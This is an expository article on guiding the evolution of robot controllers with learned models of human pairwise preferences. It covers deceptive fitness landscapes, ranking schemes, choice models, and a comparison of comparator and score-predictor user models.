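# Learning models of user preferences to guide the evolution of robot controllers

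## Evolving robot controllers and why people are asked to judge them

In evolutionary robotics, a computer designs robots, or the programs that control them, by trial, selection and random change. The computer needs a way to score each trial, but on some tasks the obvious score leads the search to a poor design and keeps it there. One remedy is to ask a person to watch pairs of robot behaviours and say which is better. A program learns to predict her answers, and its predictions help decide which designs survive. The computer can score thousands of trials while she looks at one, but her preferences can guide the search away from poor designs where the obvious score would trap it.

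### How a controller evolves

A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. It is often a small neural network, which takes in sensor values, multiplies the value on each connection by a number called its weight, and uses the resulting sums to drive the motors. In their survey *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) report that about 40% of work in the field uses neural networks. They argue for leaving the controller's design to a search because people usually know what they want an autonomous robot to do but not how it will do it.

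*Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual cycle. The computer starts with a population of controllers with random weights and runs each one on a robot for a fixed time. A rule called the fitness function turns a record of the robot's behaviour during that time into a number. High-scoring controllers become parents. To produce the next generation, the computer copies the parents, changes some of the copied weights at random (mutation), and sometimes mixes the weights of two parents (crossover). It then tests the new population in the same way, and repeats the cycle until a controller is good enough or the allotted trials run out.

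That one fitness number is the only information the search gets about the task. Nelson and colleagues think the fitness function often limits how good a controller can get on a complex task. In their view, scores rise for a while and then flatten because the function no longer separates better controllers from worse ones.

Trials on a physical robot take time and wear out the machine, so much of this work runs in a physics simulator. However, evolution can exploit quirks of the simulated world, and a controller that depends on them may fail on the real robot. This problem is called the "reality gap". The wall and maze experiments below all ran in simulation, so they provide evidence about search but don't test whether the controllers would work on a real robot.

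### The robot and the wall

A task in *Combining fitness-based search and user modeling in evolutionary robotics* (Bongard and Hornby, 2013) illustrates the trouble with fitness. *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems* (Hornby and Bongard, 2015), the final report of a project for the US Army Research Office, describes the task most fully. A four-legged robot has to get round a wall to a target on the far side. The robot is a square plate on four rigid vertical legs, and each leg swings on a single joint through 45 degrees either way. The plate and the four legs each have one light sensor and one touch sensor, and a compass brings the total to 11 sensors. Every sensor connects directly to each of the four leg motors, so a controller consists of 11 × 4 = 44 weights.

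The search uses a population of 30 controllers, with starting weights between −1 and 1, and gives each a trial of 1,000 time steps. To form the next generation, it keeps the controllers that no other controller beats on both fitness and age (younger counts as better), adds one random newcomer, and fills the remaining places with mutated copies of the ones it kept. The age rule is meant to stop older, already optimized controllers from displacing new ones. Task fitness, the part of the score that comes from the task without any human judgement, rewards closeness to the target, measured by how near the robot's light readings over the trial come to the readings at the target position.

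At first this works. Robots that walk towards the target score higher than those that wander off, so the population gets better at walking towards it. Once a robot reaches the wall, though, it is about as close to the target as it can get without going round. A mutant that veers off towards the wall's edge spends its trial further from the target, unless it gets all the way round in one go, so it scores lower and selection removes it. Hornby and Bongard roughly estimate that a robot can score as high as 0.88 out of 1 without ever rounding the wall.

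Standing at the wall is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, although better solutions exist elsewhere. A task is deceptive when its fitness function leads the search towards a local optimum and away from the best solution. The possible controllers can be pictured as a landscape in which height represents fitness. Hornby and Bongard describe a deceptive landscape as having a wide region where every uphill path ends at the local optimum, and a much narrower region where uphill paths lead to the best solution.

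A fitness score that looks sensible can badly mislead the search, as a maze experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) shows. The experiment evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot, with higher fitness for finishing nearer the goal. In the harder of the two mazes, dead ends led close to the goal, and the search had to pass through behaviours with much lower fitness before it could find one that reached the goal. Fitness-based search solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, each with up to 250,000 trials. Assigning fitness at random worked about as well, solving the maze in 4 of 40 runs.

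They call the intermediate behaviours that lead to a solution stepping stones, and they argue that the search fails because the fitness function doesn't reward them. Their remedy, novelty search, needs no human. It ignores the goal and rewards a controller for ending up somewhere that earlier controllers had not, and it solved the same maze in 39 of 40 runs. But when they removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could leave the maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2. Outside the maze, a robot can keep reaching new places without getting any better at solving it. With so much open space, the search needed some guidance other than closeness to the goal.

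### What a person can see

Someone watching the wall task would probably notice after a few trials that the robots were stuck. She would also see that a robot stumbling towards the edge of the wall is more promising than one standing squarely in front of it, even though the stumbling robot scores lower. Hornby and Bongard base their method on such judgments, arguing that people have good intuitions about legged movement and can tell by eye when a search has stalled.

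But their own wall experiments don't test that claim. The judge was a simulated user, a program that always preferred whichever robot stood further to the right halfway through the trial. The experiments assume the human insight and test what a search can do with it.

The same report has a second example, in which the user's preference conflicts with the score. A robot is supposed to travel by swinging underneath a row of hanging rungs, but evolution produced one that swung up between the rungs and walked along the tops. A user who spots this can change the task by placing planks just above the rungs so that the robot bumps into them. Or she can leave the task alone and keep saying that she prefers a robot that swings properly, even if it soon falls off, over one that walks along the top and gets slightly further.

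### Interactive evolution

Interactive evolution is evolutionary search in which a person's judgements help determine selection. It is much older than the wall task. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, traces it to work that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in 1986. Dawkins's program drew branching, insect-like figures called biomorphs from a set of genetic parameters. The user picked the ones she liked, and the program bred the next set from those. The computer artist Karl Sims applied the idea in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), where users steered the evolution of images, textures and animations by choosing among them.

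Most of the early work stayed close to art and design, because nobody has a formula for a good picture. Takagi counts 42 papers on graphics and animation and 29 on industrial design, against 14 on control and robotics. *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization* (Powers, Pell and Bongard, 2020), a later paper from Bongard's laboratory, gives the same motive, with "be interesting" as its example of a goal that is hard to describe mathematically. The wall task does have a formula, which gives a robot at the target the best possible reading, but its readings on the way there are misleading.

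*A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014) offers the best evidence that real people can supply what such a formula lacks. It used Lehman and Stanley's mazes. Six users familiar with evolutionary algorithms looked at the tracks of twelve robots at a time and picked the promising ones. They then chose the computer's next step: breed one more generation, run a short novelty search starting from the picks, or optimise for closeness to the goal. In the hard maze they reached a solution after 7,481 trials on average, while novelty search alone needed 33,320. Fitness-based search succeeded in only 4 of 30 runs. Users made about 32 choices per solution.

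The users could see the maze from above, so to make the comparison fair, Woolley and Stanley gave a fitness function the same advantage by adding rewards for passing waypoints along the true route. That search still took 26,954 trials. They think users notice more than the route. For instance, a track that doubles back on itself before rejoining the right path is a bad sign, and hardly anyone would think to write that into a formula.

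Human judgement did less well in another of their comparisons, in which five people worked on the hard maze without the novelty option. They could see just as much, but they needed 24,447 trials and nearly 1,180 operations per solution. Human judgement therefore seems to help mainly when the computer does most of the exploring and provides varied candidates to choose from. A maze seen from above is also about as favourable a test of human judgement as one could pick. Woolley and Stanley expect the same advantage with walking robots, where a person can spot a promising leg movement even if the robot then falls over, but they did not test this.

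User fatigue is the main drawback of interactive evolution. Takagi puts the normal limit at 10 or 20 generations. Populations must also be small, because the candidates have to fit on a screen or, if they are sounds or films played one after another, in the user's memory. A user who judges 12 candidates per generation for 20 generations sees 240 behaviours, whereas novelty search evaluated about 35,000 to solve the hard maze. Hornby and Bongard (2012), in *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, state that interesting results typically require tens of thousands of evaluations, which is orders of magnitude more than one person can provide.

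The wall experiments show the same mismatch. Hornby and Bongard ran 300 half-hour searches with one simulated user that answered once a minute, so each run had at most about 30 answers. The runs totaled 937,443 generations, or about 3,100 each. (Hornby and Bongard report an average of 312, which does not match their total.) Each answer therefore had to guide roughly a hundred generations of 30 controllers.

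### The loop

A user model is a program trained on a person's past judgements to predict how she would judge behaviours she has not seen, and it can keep making predictions for as long as the computer runs. Takagi thought a perfect model of one person's preferences would be hard to build, and he saw the strength of interactive evolution as putting the person herself into the search as a black box. His survey still counts 16 papers on predicting users' ratings. Hornby and Bongard credit Schmidt and Lipson with being the first to use a continually updated user model to drive an interactive search. Such a model does not have to be perfect, because the person stays involved in the search and can correct it.

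Hornby and Bongard built their 2012 version, The Approximate User, for a drawing task with a simulated user, and there the model's judgement was the whole of the fitness. In the robot work it shares the job with task fitness. The steps are much the same in both:

1. Show the user some behaviours from the current population. In the robot work this is always a pair.
2. Let her compare them. In the robot work she has to choose one of the two and cannot skip. The program stores this pairwise comparison with all the earlier ones.
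3. Train the user model on the stored comparisons, until its predictions agree with the answers she has given. In the wall task the model is a second neural network, separate from the ones that control the robots.
4. Search with it. Evolution runs on for many generations, and the model's predictions stand in for her opinion of each new controller. In the wall task the search waits for her first answer and never pauses for her again.
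5. Show her new behaviours, which the search has produced in the meantime, so that her next answers can correct the model where it has gone wrong.

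## What one comparison tells the algorithm

When the user picks the stumbling robot over the one standing at the wall, the program stores only that the first robot's behaviour is better than the second's. It doesn't store how much better it is, why, or whether either behaviour was good.

One comparison gives the algorithm at most one bit of information. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that teaching a robot something as simple as walking forward takes over 700 comparisons. The wall experiments used about 30 per run, but there task fitness also helped guide the search. An algorithm can learn more from each answer only by assuming something about the user, usually that she is consistent.

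### Ratings, rankings and demonstrations

Other kinds of feedback carry more information but require more effort from the user. With ratings, she gives each behaviour a number, so the program learns how much better one behaviour is than another, as well as which is better. But she has to rate consistently. If she gives 7 out of 10 to the first robot that moves at all, she has little room left to give a higher score to one that gets around the wall.

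Scales also differ between people. Yannakakis, Maragoudakis and Hallam (2009), in *Preference Learning for Cognitive Modeling*, wanted to predict which versions of a game children found more fun. Players stamped on tiles as they lit up. Each of 72 children aged eight to ten played two versions for 90 seconds at a time and said which was more fun. The researchers avoided turning the children's rankings into numbers because one child's numbers might not mean the same as another's. A comparison needs fewer assumptions about what a child means by "fun". But as the researchers point out, these answers only narrow down the underlying values. If a child prefers A to B, the values could be 2 and 1, or 100 and 0.

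In a ranking, the user puts several behaviours in order at once. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) note that rankings of three, four and five items imply 3, 6 and 10 pairs. They add that people may struggle to give a full ranking when the differences are subtle, which is one reason so many studies use only pairs. The groupwise method is a compromise in which the user says which of two groups of videos is closer to what she wants. In a simulation study, it produced robot behaviour that earned 69% more reward than behaviour from the standard pairwise method.

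A demonstration can convey far more than a choice between two attempts because it shows the robot what to do. However, Powers and colleagues point out that a person can demonstrate by acting out a movement only if the robot's body is enough like a human's, and by remote control only if the robot is mechanically simple. A robot made of a square plate on four rigid legs is poorly suited to having its movements acted out by a person.

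Evolution can work without knowing how much better one candidate is than another, because selection often needs only their order. *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023) uses this in a method called SortCMA. It is based on CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method that samples candidates around a current best guess and moves the guess towards the better ones. SortCMA replaces the fitness calculation with a sorting routine in which the user says which of two candidates she prefers. The shortage of answers is a bigger problem than not knowing the size of the differences. In the worst case, any sorting routine needs at least 108 answers to put 30 controllers in order, and the wall searches ran for thousands of generations.

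### Getting more pairs from the same answers

Hornby and Bongard's drawing system stores the user's answers in a relations graph. Each design the user has seen is a point, and an arrow runs from the preferred design to the other one. Their robot system uses a preference table instead, with a row and a column for each behaviour. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the user preferred i to j, −1 if she preferred j, and 0 if the preference is unknown.

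Both systems assume that preferences are transitive: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Take four robots at the wall. A walks towards the edge, B stumbles that way and falls, C stands facing the wall, and D falls over at the start. The user prefers A to B and then B to C, and she hasn't judged D yet. The table now looks like this, with an asterisk on the entries that the program inferred:

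| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1* | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | −1* | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she then prefers C to D, the program can also put D below A and B. Three answers have produced six ordered pairs. A chain of ten behaviours needs nine answers and yields 45 pairs.

The gain depends on which pairs she sees. If she had preferred A to B, A to C and A to D, her three answers would have given only three pairs and left the order of B, C and D unknown. In practice the graph is usually between these extremes. Hornby and Bongard's example has six designs and five arrows, which imply nine relations.

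A screen with many designs gives the algorithm more comparisons than a single pair does. The drawing system showed up to 15 designs at a time, and the simulated user selected the best one plus up to two others that scored within 10% of it. Each selected design counts as better than each unselected one, so choosing 3 of 15 yields 3 × 12 = 36 ordered pairs. A full ranking of the 15 would yield 105, adding the 3 pairs among the selected designs and the 66 among the unselected ones. The simulated user scored every design on the screen, but a real person may leave a design unselected because she never looked at it.

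Inferred pairs aren't new evidence about the user. If her preferences are transitive, her earlier answers already implied "A over C". Inferred pairs can still help a model learn, as Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) found in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to earn a numerical reward. They estimated that reward from 500 answers about recorded clips of simulated robots, given by a script with access to the true reward. In one version, each answer compared a new pair of clips. In the other, the script compared each new clip with earlier ones until the clip had a place in a ranked list, and training used all the pairs that the list implied.

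With the same 500 answers, the ranked lists raised success from 11% to 52% on closing a box and from 70% to 96% on pulling a lever, but only from 77% to 79% on turning a dial. Each answer produced about 11 pairs on average. The clips were less varied, because the method added about one new clip for every two answers, while fresh pairs add two new clips per answer. Choi and colleagues think the lists work because they recover some information about how strongly one clip is preferred to another. If C beats B and B beats A, then C must be further ahead of A than of B, and a model trained on all three pairs can learn this.

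### Placing a new controller

Hornby and Bongard's robot system also builds a ranked list. To place a new controller among n that the user has already judged, the program uses a version of binary search, which keeps halving the range of possible positions. This avoids showing her the new controller against each of the n in turn.

To place a new controller in the list, the program first scores each judged controller by the number of others it beat minus the number that beat it. It then shows the new controller against the highest scorer. If the new controller wins, it goes to the top and the search ends. Otherwise, the program shows it against the lowest scorer, and if the new one loses, it goes to the bottom. If it falls between the two, the program shows it against the controller nearest the middle of the remaining range, and repeats this until only one position is left. After each answer,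 the program infers every other comparison that transitivity implies. Placing the controller takes at least one answer and at most 2 + log₂ n, rounded up.

Take n = 16, with 1 as the worst controller and 16 as the best, and suppose the new one belongs between 10 and 11:

| Answer | New controller shown against | User prefers | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | below 16 |
| 2 | 1 | the new one | between 1 and 16 |
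| 3 | 8 | the new one | between 8 and 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | between 8 and 12 |
| 5 | 10 | the new one | between 10 and 12 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | between 10 and 11 |

So six answers determine all 16 relations. Starting in the middle would have taken at most five, so checking the two ends first adds one answer in the worst case. The checks save answers when the search keeps improving, because placing a controller that beats all the earlier ones takes one answer, while plain halving would take at least four.

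The number of answers each placement takes greatly affects how much a half-hour run can collect. If every placement took the maximum number of answers, 30 answers would rank only nine controllers and yield 36 pairs. If each new controller beat all the earlier ones, the same 30 answers would rank 31 controllers and yield 465 pairs. The user model can train on a new controller only after its placement is finished, because training uses only controllers whose relations to one another are all known.

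Powers and colleagues later used a simpler scheme, a binary tree. A new candidate starts at the top of the tree, and the user says whether it is better than the candidate there. If it is, it moves right; otherwise it moves left. The comparisons continue until it reaches an empty place. The program then turns that place into a number for the search to use. The first candidate gets 0, a new best gets one more than the previous best, and a new worst gets one less than the previous worst. Any other candidate gets the average of the two candidates directly above it in the tree. These numbers encode only positions, so a candidate at 0.5 need not be halfway in quality between those at 0 and 1.

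Powers and colleagues acknowledge that the tree needs about log₂ n questions only if it is balanced. If each candidate is better than the last, the tree becomes a single line to the right, and every new candidate has to be compared with all the earlier ones. Hornby and Bongard's procedure handles that case with one question.

### Answers as probabilities

A preference table treats every answer as certain, so a wrong answer can put many wrong entries in the table. Much of the later work uses a probabilistic model of choice. It supposes that the user has a hidden value R for each behaviour and usually, though not always, picks the behaviour with the higher value. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, use it to learn how people want a robot arm to hand them objects. In its general form, the Luce-Shepard choice model, the probability of picking a behaviour is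 exp(R) for that behaviour divided by the sum of exp(R) over all the behaviours on show. With two behaviours this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 0.2 gives about 55%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The user's choices are therefore nearly random when the values are close and fairly reliable when they are far apart. Dennler and colleagues say that real people's rankings also get noisier when the behaviours look alike.

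The model can also be used to calculate how much the program learns from one comparison. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the user valuing A one unit above B and one unit below it. If she picks A, the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 73% by Bayes' rule. If she judged the pair afresh three times and picked A each time, it would rise to 95%. One pick of B would cancel one pick of A. If the possible gap were 0.2 either way instead of one unit, her first pick of A would raise the probability to only 55%. The preference table would hold a 1 in all these cases.

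The formula uses only differences in R, so adding the same constant to every R changes nothing, as Choi and colleagues note. Comparisons therefore can't reveal whether the user likes both robots or dislikes both, however many she makes. The size of a difference determines how often she contradicts herself. If she picked A in 73 of 100 showings, the best estimate of the difference would be about 1. But she normally sees a pair once, and a single answer fits the formula best if the difference is infinite. Choi and colleagues keep their model's outputs within fixed bounds, which rules out an infinite difference.

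*Programming by Feedback* (2014), which also has an expert compare pairs of solutions to train controllers, assumes a threshold instead of Bradley-Terry. When the difference in value, z, is larger than the threshold, the expert always picks the better solution. Below the threshold, she picks it with probability (1 + z)/2, which is 1/2 when z is 0. Under Bradley-Terry, even an obvious choice has some chance of going wrong. The threshold seems closer to the truth when one robot rounds the wall and the other falls over at once, unless the user clicks on the wrong robot by mistake.

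The Plackett-Luce model extends the choice model to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the user picks the best behaviour, then the best of the rest, and so on. With three behaviours worth 2, 1 and 0, she puts the best one first with probability 67% and then orders the other two correctly with probability 73%, so she gets the whole ranking right only 49% of the time. Splitting the ranking into pairs and treating each as a separate answer is simpler, but it counts pairs implied by the others as new evidence. This seems to do little harm in practice. Choi and colleagues got better results from pairs in most cases. Katkuri and colleagues, who used a vision-language model (a program that interprets images and text) as the judge, found neither method clearly better across three robot-arm tasks.

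Binary search assumes that every answer is right, but under the Bradley-Terry model some will be wrong. In *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) proved favourable guarantees for Quicksort, a standard sorting routine, when the answers follow this model. They also found that sorting the same items repeatedly did as well as the best existing methods of choosing comparisons, with a tiny fraction of the computation. In repeated sorting, however, later answers can correct earlier ones, whereas the wall program places each controller once and doesn't revisit it.

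### Forced choices, ties and circles

Early in a search, most pairs consist of two bad controllers. The user might see two robots that twitch and go nowhere, and the wall system still requires her to prefer one. The table records her arbitrary choice as a 1, the same value it would record if she chose a robot for getting around the wall. This problem didn't arise with the simulated user, which could distinguish robots by differences no person would see.

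In the study by Yannakakis and colleagues, each child played the same two versions of a game in both orders, and some preferred A in one round and B in the other. A child who picks the first game both times may like whatever comes first, or may find the two equally fun and have no way to say so. The researchers found no significant effect of order overall, but they attribute part of their models' errors to making children choose between games they could hardly tell apart.

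The obvious remedy is to allow a third answer, "equal". Choi and colleagues do this, and in training, a tie pushes the predicted probability towards 50%. A preference table would need a separate mark for ties, since 0 already stands for pairs that the user hasn't compared. Ties also make transitivity less plausible. Choi and colleagues assume that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Yet a user who can't see a difference of five centimetres may call each of ten neighbouring pairs equal and still see that the last robot is half a metre ahead of the first. Calling more pairs equal also discards information. When Choi and colleagues had their scripted judge do this, the advantage of ranked lists shrank, and on one task it disappeared.

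Preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of values fits these answers, because R(A) would have to be higher than itself. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning language models, gives two well-known causes. The answers may be pooled from groups who want different things, or a single user may judge different pairs by different features.

The user's preferences can form a circle without any mistake on her part. Suppose robot A has got furthest towards the edge of the wall but wobbles the most, C is the steadiest but has got the least far, and B is in between on both. The user goes by progress when she can see a difference and by steadiness when she can't. A and B look about equally far along, so she prefers B, which is steadier. B and C also look about equally far along, so she prefers C to B. But A is visibly ahead of C, so she prefers A to C, which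 completes the circle.

A program that assumes transitivity may never detect that a user's preferences are circular. If she prefers C to B and B to A, the program records that she prefers C to A without asking her to compare them. If she would have chosen A, that entry is wrong, but the data still look consistent. Asking her to compare C and A would help only if the user model could represent circular preferences. A model that gives each behaviour a single score can't do this, but one that evaluates two behaviours together can.

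## Models that pick the better of two behaviours and models that give a score

A user model can be a comparator or a score predictor. A comparator takes two behaviours and predicts which one the user prefers. A score predictor takes one behaviour and predicts a number for how much she likes it. They learn from her answers in different ways, and in the only test that compared them directly, the comparator did much better on the harder task.

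### What each model learns from

A model that picks the better of two behaviours can learn directly from the user's answers. If she preferred A to B, the program gives the model a numerical description of both behaviours and adjusts the model until its output favours A. Every ranked pair is a training example, whether the user ranked it or the program inferred the ranking.

A score predictor needs a target number for each behaviour, which the user supplies in some systems. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation through Fuzzy Systems* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) describes several programs that estimate the score a user would give. If the user only compares behaviours, the program has to assign the numbers itself, based on the order of her preferences.

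The program can rank 30 controllers with a score predictor by running it once on each controller and sorting the results. A comparator would need 435 predictions to compare every pair, and the program would still have to turn those predictions into a ranking. But some selection methods don't need a full ranking. In a tournament of size two, the program draws two controllers at random and the better one becomes a parent, so one prediction from a comparator is enough.

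### The user as a hidden system

The comparator grew out of work on a different problem, discovering how an unknown system works with as few experiments as possible. In *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, Bongard and Lipson (2005) evolved two populations side by side, one of candidate models of the system and one of tests to run on it. Evolution favours tests that bring out new information or a desirable behaviour.

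*Actively probing and modeling users in interactive coevolution* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2006) treats a person as the unknown system to be modeled. As Hornby and Bongard describe the method, neural networks modeled the user by predicting which of two designs the user would prefer, and each test showed the user a pair of designs. The user's answer became new data for the networks.

*Co-evolving Fitness Predictors for Accelerating and Reducing Evaluations* (2006), a longer paper by the same pair, explains why a rough model may be good enough. They trained predictors to tell good solutions from bad ones with much less computation than a full evaluation. They applied the method to drawings made of pen strokes and report that it modelled the user's preferences well with fewer than ten prompts.

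### Turning comparisons into scores

A year earlier, Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005) had instead used comparisons to build a model that predicts scores. They presented it in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (an iGA, or interactive genetic algorithm, is a form of interactive evolution). A patent by three of the researchers, the University of Illinois' *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, describes the method in detail. Its model also learns from each new round of answers and helps to produce the next candidates, so Schmidt and Lipson may not have been the first to guide an interactive search with a continually updated user model, although Hornby and Bongard thought they were.

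The user sees two solutions at a time and says which is better, or that she can't choose. Her answers give a partial order, which ranks some pairs of solutions but not others. For each solution, the program counts how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of answers, and how many beat it. It combines the two counts into a fitness value and ranks all the solutions by that value. Then it fits a function to the ranking by support vector regression, a method that ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance. The program searches separately for solutions that the function rates highly and mixes these into the next set for the user to judge.

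The inventors want such a function to keep solutions in the order the user gave them and to make useful predictions about solutions beyond the range she has seen. They argue that a common shortcut, which scores a new solution by averaging its nearest judged neighbours, can fail at both. Suppose each solution is a number, higher numbers are better, and the user's judgements have given the solutions 40, 42 and 45 fitness values of 40, 42 and 45. The average of the three is 42.3, so a new solution, 41, gets a higher fitness than 42. An average also can't exceed the highest value in it, so if the search found 50, the model would still rate it at 42.3, below the 45 she has already seen.

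One person with no experience of evolutionary methods tested the system, doing ten runs at each of eight problem sizes. The task was OneMax, a standard exercise in which the best string of 0s and 1s is the one with the most 1s. The inventors report that she needed three to seven times fewer judgements than ordinary interactive evolution would, but the figure for ordinary evolution came from a theoretical calculation, and she never used a version without the model. OneMax also suits the method very well because each digit adds to the score independently, as their linear function assumes. The inventors say that a problem in which the parts interact may need a more complicated function.

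### The Approximate User

Hornby and Bongard built two versions of The Approximate User, one with a comparator and one with a score predictor, and ran both on the same task. Each version trains its model on the relations graph, then uses it as the fitness function to evolve the next designs.

The population is five times the number of designs on the screen, so a screen of 15 designs means a population of 75. It evolves for 25 generations, and tournaments of size two choose the parents. Mutation produces 65% of new designs and recombination the other 35%. To keep the population varied, the program uses deterministic crowding, in which a new design competes for a place with the parent it most resembles. Over 25 generations of 75 designs, the search fills nearly 1,900 places in the population for every 15 designs the user sees.

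Each user model consists of three small neural networks. Each network has one hidden layer of seven units and only 40% of the possible connections, and its weights start between −0.1 and 0.1. The program trains it by backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce errors, and stops after 50 passes through the data or once the error falls below 0.001. The comparator has two outputs, "better" and "worse", and their sizes indicate the level of confidence in the prediction. Hornby and Bongard expect contradictory answers to lower this confidence but reduce accuracy only slightly.

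The networks receive a short description of each design instead of a picture. For a drawing made of four connected lines, the description gives the length of each line relative to the average, the three angles between the lines, the tilt of the first line and the average length. The score predictor therefore takes nine numbers as input, and the comparator takes eighteen because it receives two designs.

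The score predictor also needs target numbers, which the program gets by sorting the designs into layers. Designs that no other design beats form the top layer. The program removes them, makes the next layer from the designs that are now unbeaten, and continues until none are left. Every design in a layer gets the same fitness value.

The four robots at the wall show how this affects the user's answers. She preferred A to B, B to C, and C to D. Suppose she has also seen a fifth robot, E, but only next to A, and preferred A. The table numbers the layers upwards from 0. The last column subtracts losses from wins, which is a simple way to combine the Illinois method's two counts.

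| Robot | Beats | Loses to | Layer | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | B, C, D, E | – | 3 | 4 |
| **B** | C, D | A | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | D | A, B | 1 | −1 |
| **D** | – | A, B, C | 0 | −3 |
| **E** | – | A | 2 | −1 |

The layers put E level with B and above C and D, although she has never compared E with any of them. The score predictor will therefore learn that E is joint second best, even if E fell over immediately. Subtracting losses from wins is more cautious and puts E level with C, but that is still a guess. The layers also space A, B, C and D equally, even if A is far better than the rest. From the same answers, a comparator would get seven ordered pairs and no information about how E compares with B, C or D.

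Sorting into layers also fails if the answers form a circle. When A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, none of the three is ever unbeaten, so the sorting can't finish. The University of Illinois system breaks such a circle by deleting its oldest answer.

### Drawing triangles and squares

Hornby and Bongard tested the two versions on drawing an equilateral triangle and a square, not on controlling a robot. A simulated user judged every drawing. For the square, it multiplied three scores between 0 and 1: how nearly the last line met the first, how equal the lines were, and how close the angles were to right angles. A closed rectangle 10% longer than it is wide scores 0.83 overall.

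The simulated user requested random drawings until one scored above 0.25, then began selecting. If a screen brought no improvement, it requested another, and after repeated failures it went back to an earlier set. It made no errors and did not tire.

For comparison, they ran ordinary interactive evolution without a user model, in which the selected drawings became the parents of the drawings on the next screen. They ran each system 250 times for each shape at each of three screen sizes. All the systems did better with a bigger screen. The results below are for the square with 15 drawings on the screen, in three rows of five. Each cell gives the share of runs that reached the target score, then the average number of selection rounds.

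| Target, as a share of the best score | No user model | Score predictor | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6%; 32.3 rounds | 87.6%; 31.0 rounds | 96.8%; 16.4 rounds |
| 90% | 72.8%; 46.5 rounds | 80.8%; 35.6 rounds | 96.8%; 19.3 rounds |
| 95% | 44.0%; 62.7 rounds | 70.4%; 42.8 rounds | 96.4%; 23.0 rounds |
| 98% | 11.2%; 73.5 rounds | 54.0%; 45.7 rounds | 90.4%; 24.8 rounds |
| 99% | 2.8%; 68.6 rounds | 45.6%; 46.3 rounds | 83.6%; 24.9 rounds |
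| 100% | 0.8%; 74.0 rounds | 32.8%; 41.6 rounds | 75.6%; 22.4 rounds |

The averages cover only the runs that succeeded. With the comparator, the average falls from 24.9 rounds at 99% to 22.4 at 100%, although no single run can reach 100% before it reaches 99%. Some slow runs must have reached 99% but never 100%, so they are not counted in the last row. Without a model, only 2 of the 250 runs drew a perfect square. The published standard deviation shows that one took 58 rounds and the other 90.

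Leaving failed runs out of the averages makes the systems that fail most often look better than they are. At the 95% target, the average for the comparator includes nearly all of its runs, while the average without a model includes only the 44% that reached the target. The figures of 62.7, 42.8 and 23.0 rounds therefore probably understate how much the models helped, but nobody knows by how much, because the failed runs might have needed any number of further rounds.

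The triangle allows a fairer comparison of speed because all 250 runs of every system reached 95% of the best score. Reaching that level took an average of 19.5 rounds without a model, 6.9 with the score predictor and 6.2 with the comparator. Either model cut the number of rounds to about a third, and the difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance. At 98%, which nearly all runs still reached, the averages were 41.0, 9.4 and 7.8. Having a model mattered far more than which kind it was on this easier shape, and the comparator had a large lead only on the square.

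Hornby and Bongard report that using a model made producing near-optimal drawings up to 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable. The speed figure is consistent with the comparator's results on the square, where the score predictor was only about 1.5 times faster than having no model, even at the higher targets. The reliability figure comes from the 99% target, which only 7 of the 250 runs without a model reached. Seven runs are enough to show a large difference but too few to measure the ratio precisely.

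A human user would probably gain less from the last few percent. For a closed rectangle to score 99%, its length and width would have to match to within about half a percent, which few people could judge by eye. At 80%, the rectangle could be 12% longer than it is wide, which many people would notice. With a target of 80%, the comparator still halved the number of rounds, but the score predictor saved almost none, and runs using it succeeded slightly less often than runs with no model. Their success rate began to drop at a target of only about 35% of the best score. Perhaps a poor early model sometimes led all 25 generations in the wrong direction, whereas a user choosing the parents herself would have noticed sooner.

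Even with the comparator, reaching 95% on the square took 23 rounds, or 345 drawings. That is slightly more than the 10 or 20 generations that Takagi gives as the normal limit for a person. The best runs produced a perfect drawing in 4 to 8 rounds.

### Why the comparator may have won

Hornby and Bongard point to the amount of training data. From the first screen of 15 drawings, the comparator has up to 36 ordered pairs to learn from. The score predictor has 15 drawings with only two target values, one for the selected drawings and one for the rest. Once the user has judged 40 drawings, the comparator can have up to 780 pairs.

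These pairs overlap heavily, so the comparator doesn't get twenty times as much information about the user. It does learn from the preferences she gave, though, while the layers include judgements she never made, such as E being as good as B. The comparator may also have had more training, because both models could make up to 50 passes through their data, and each pass covers more examples when the data consist of pairs.

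The distances between layers could also have caused trouble for the score predictor, which has to reproduce them, while the comparator only has to get the order right. The distance between two drawings depends partly on how many drawings of intermediate quality the user happened to see. Two nearly perfect squares can be several layers apart, while a crude shape and a decent one are in neighbouring layers.

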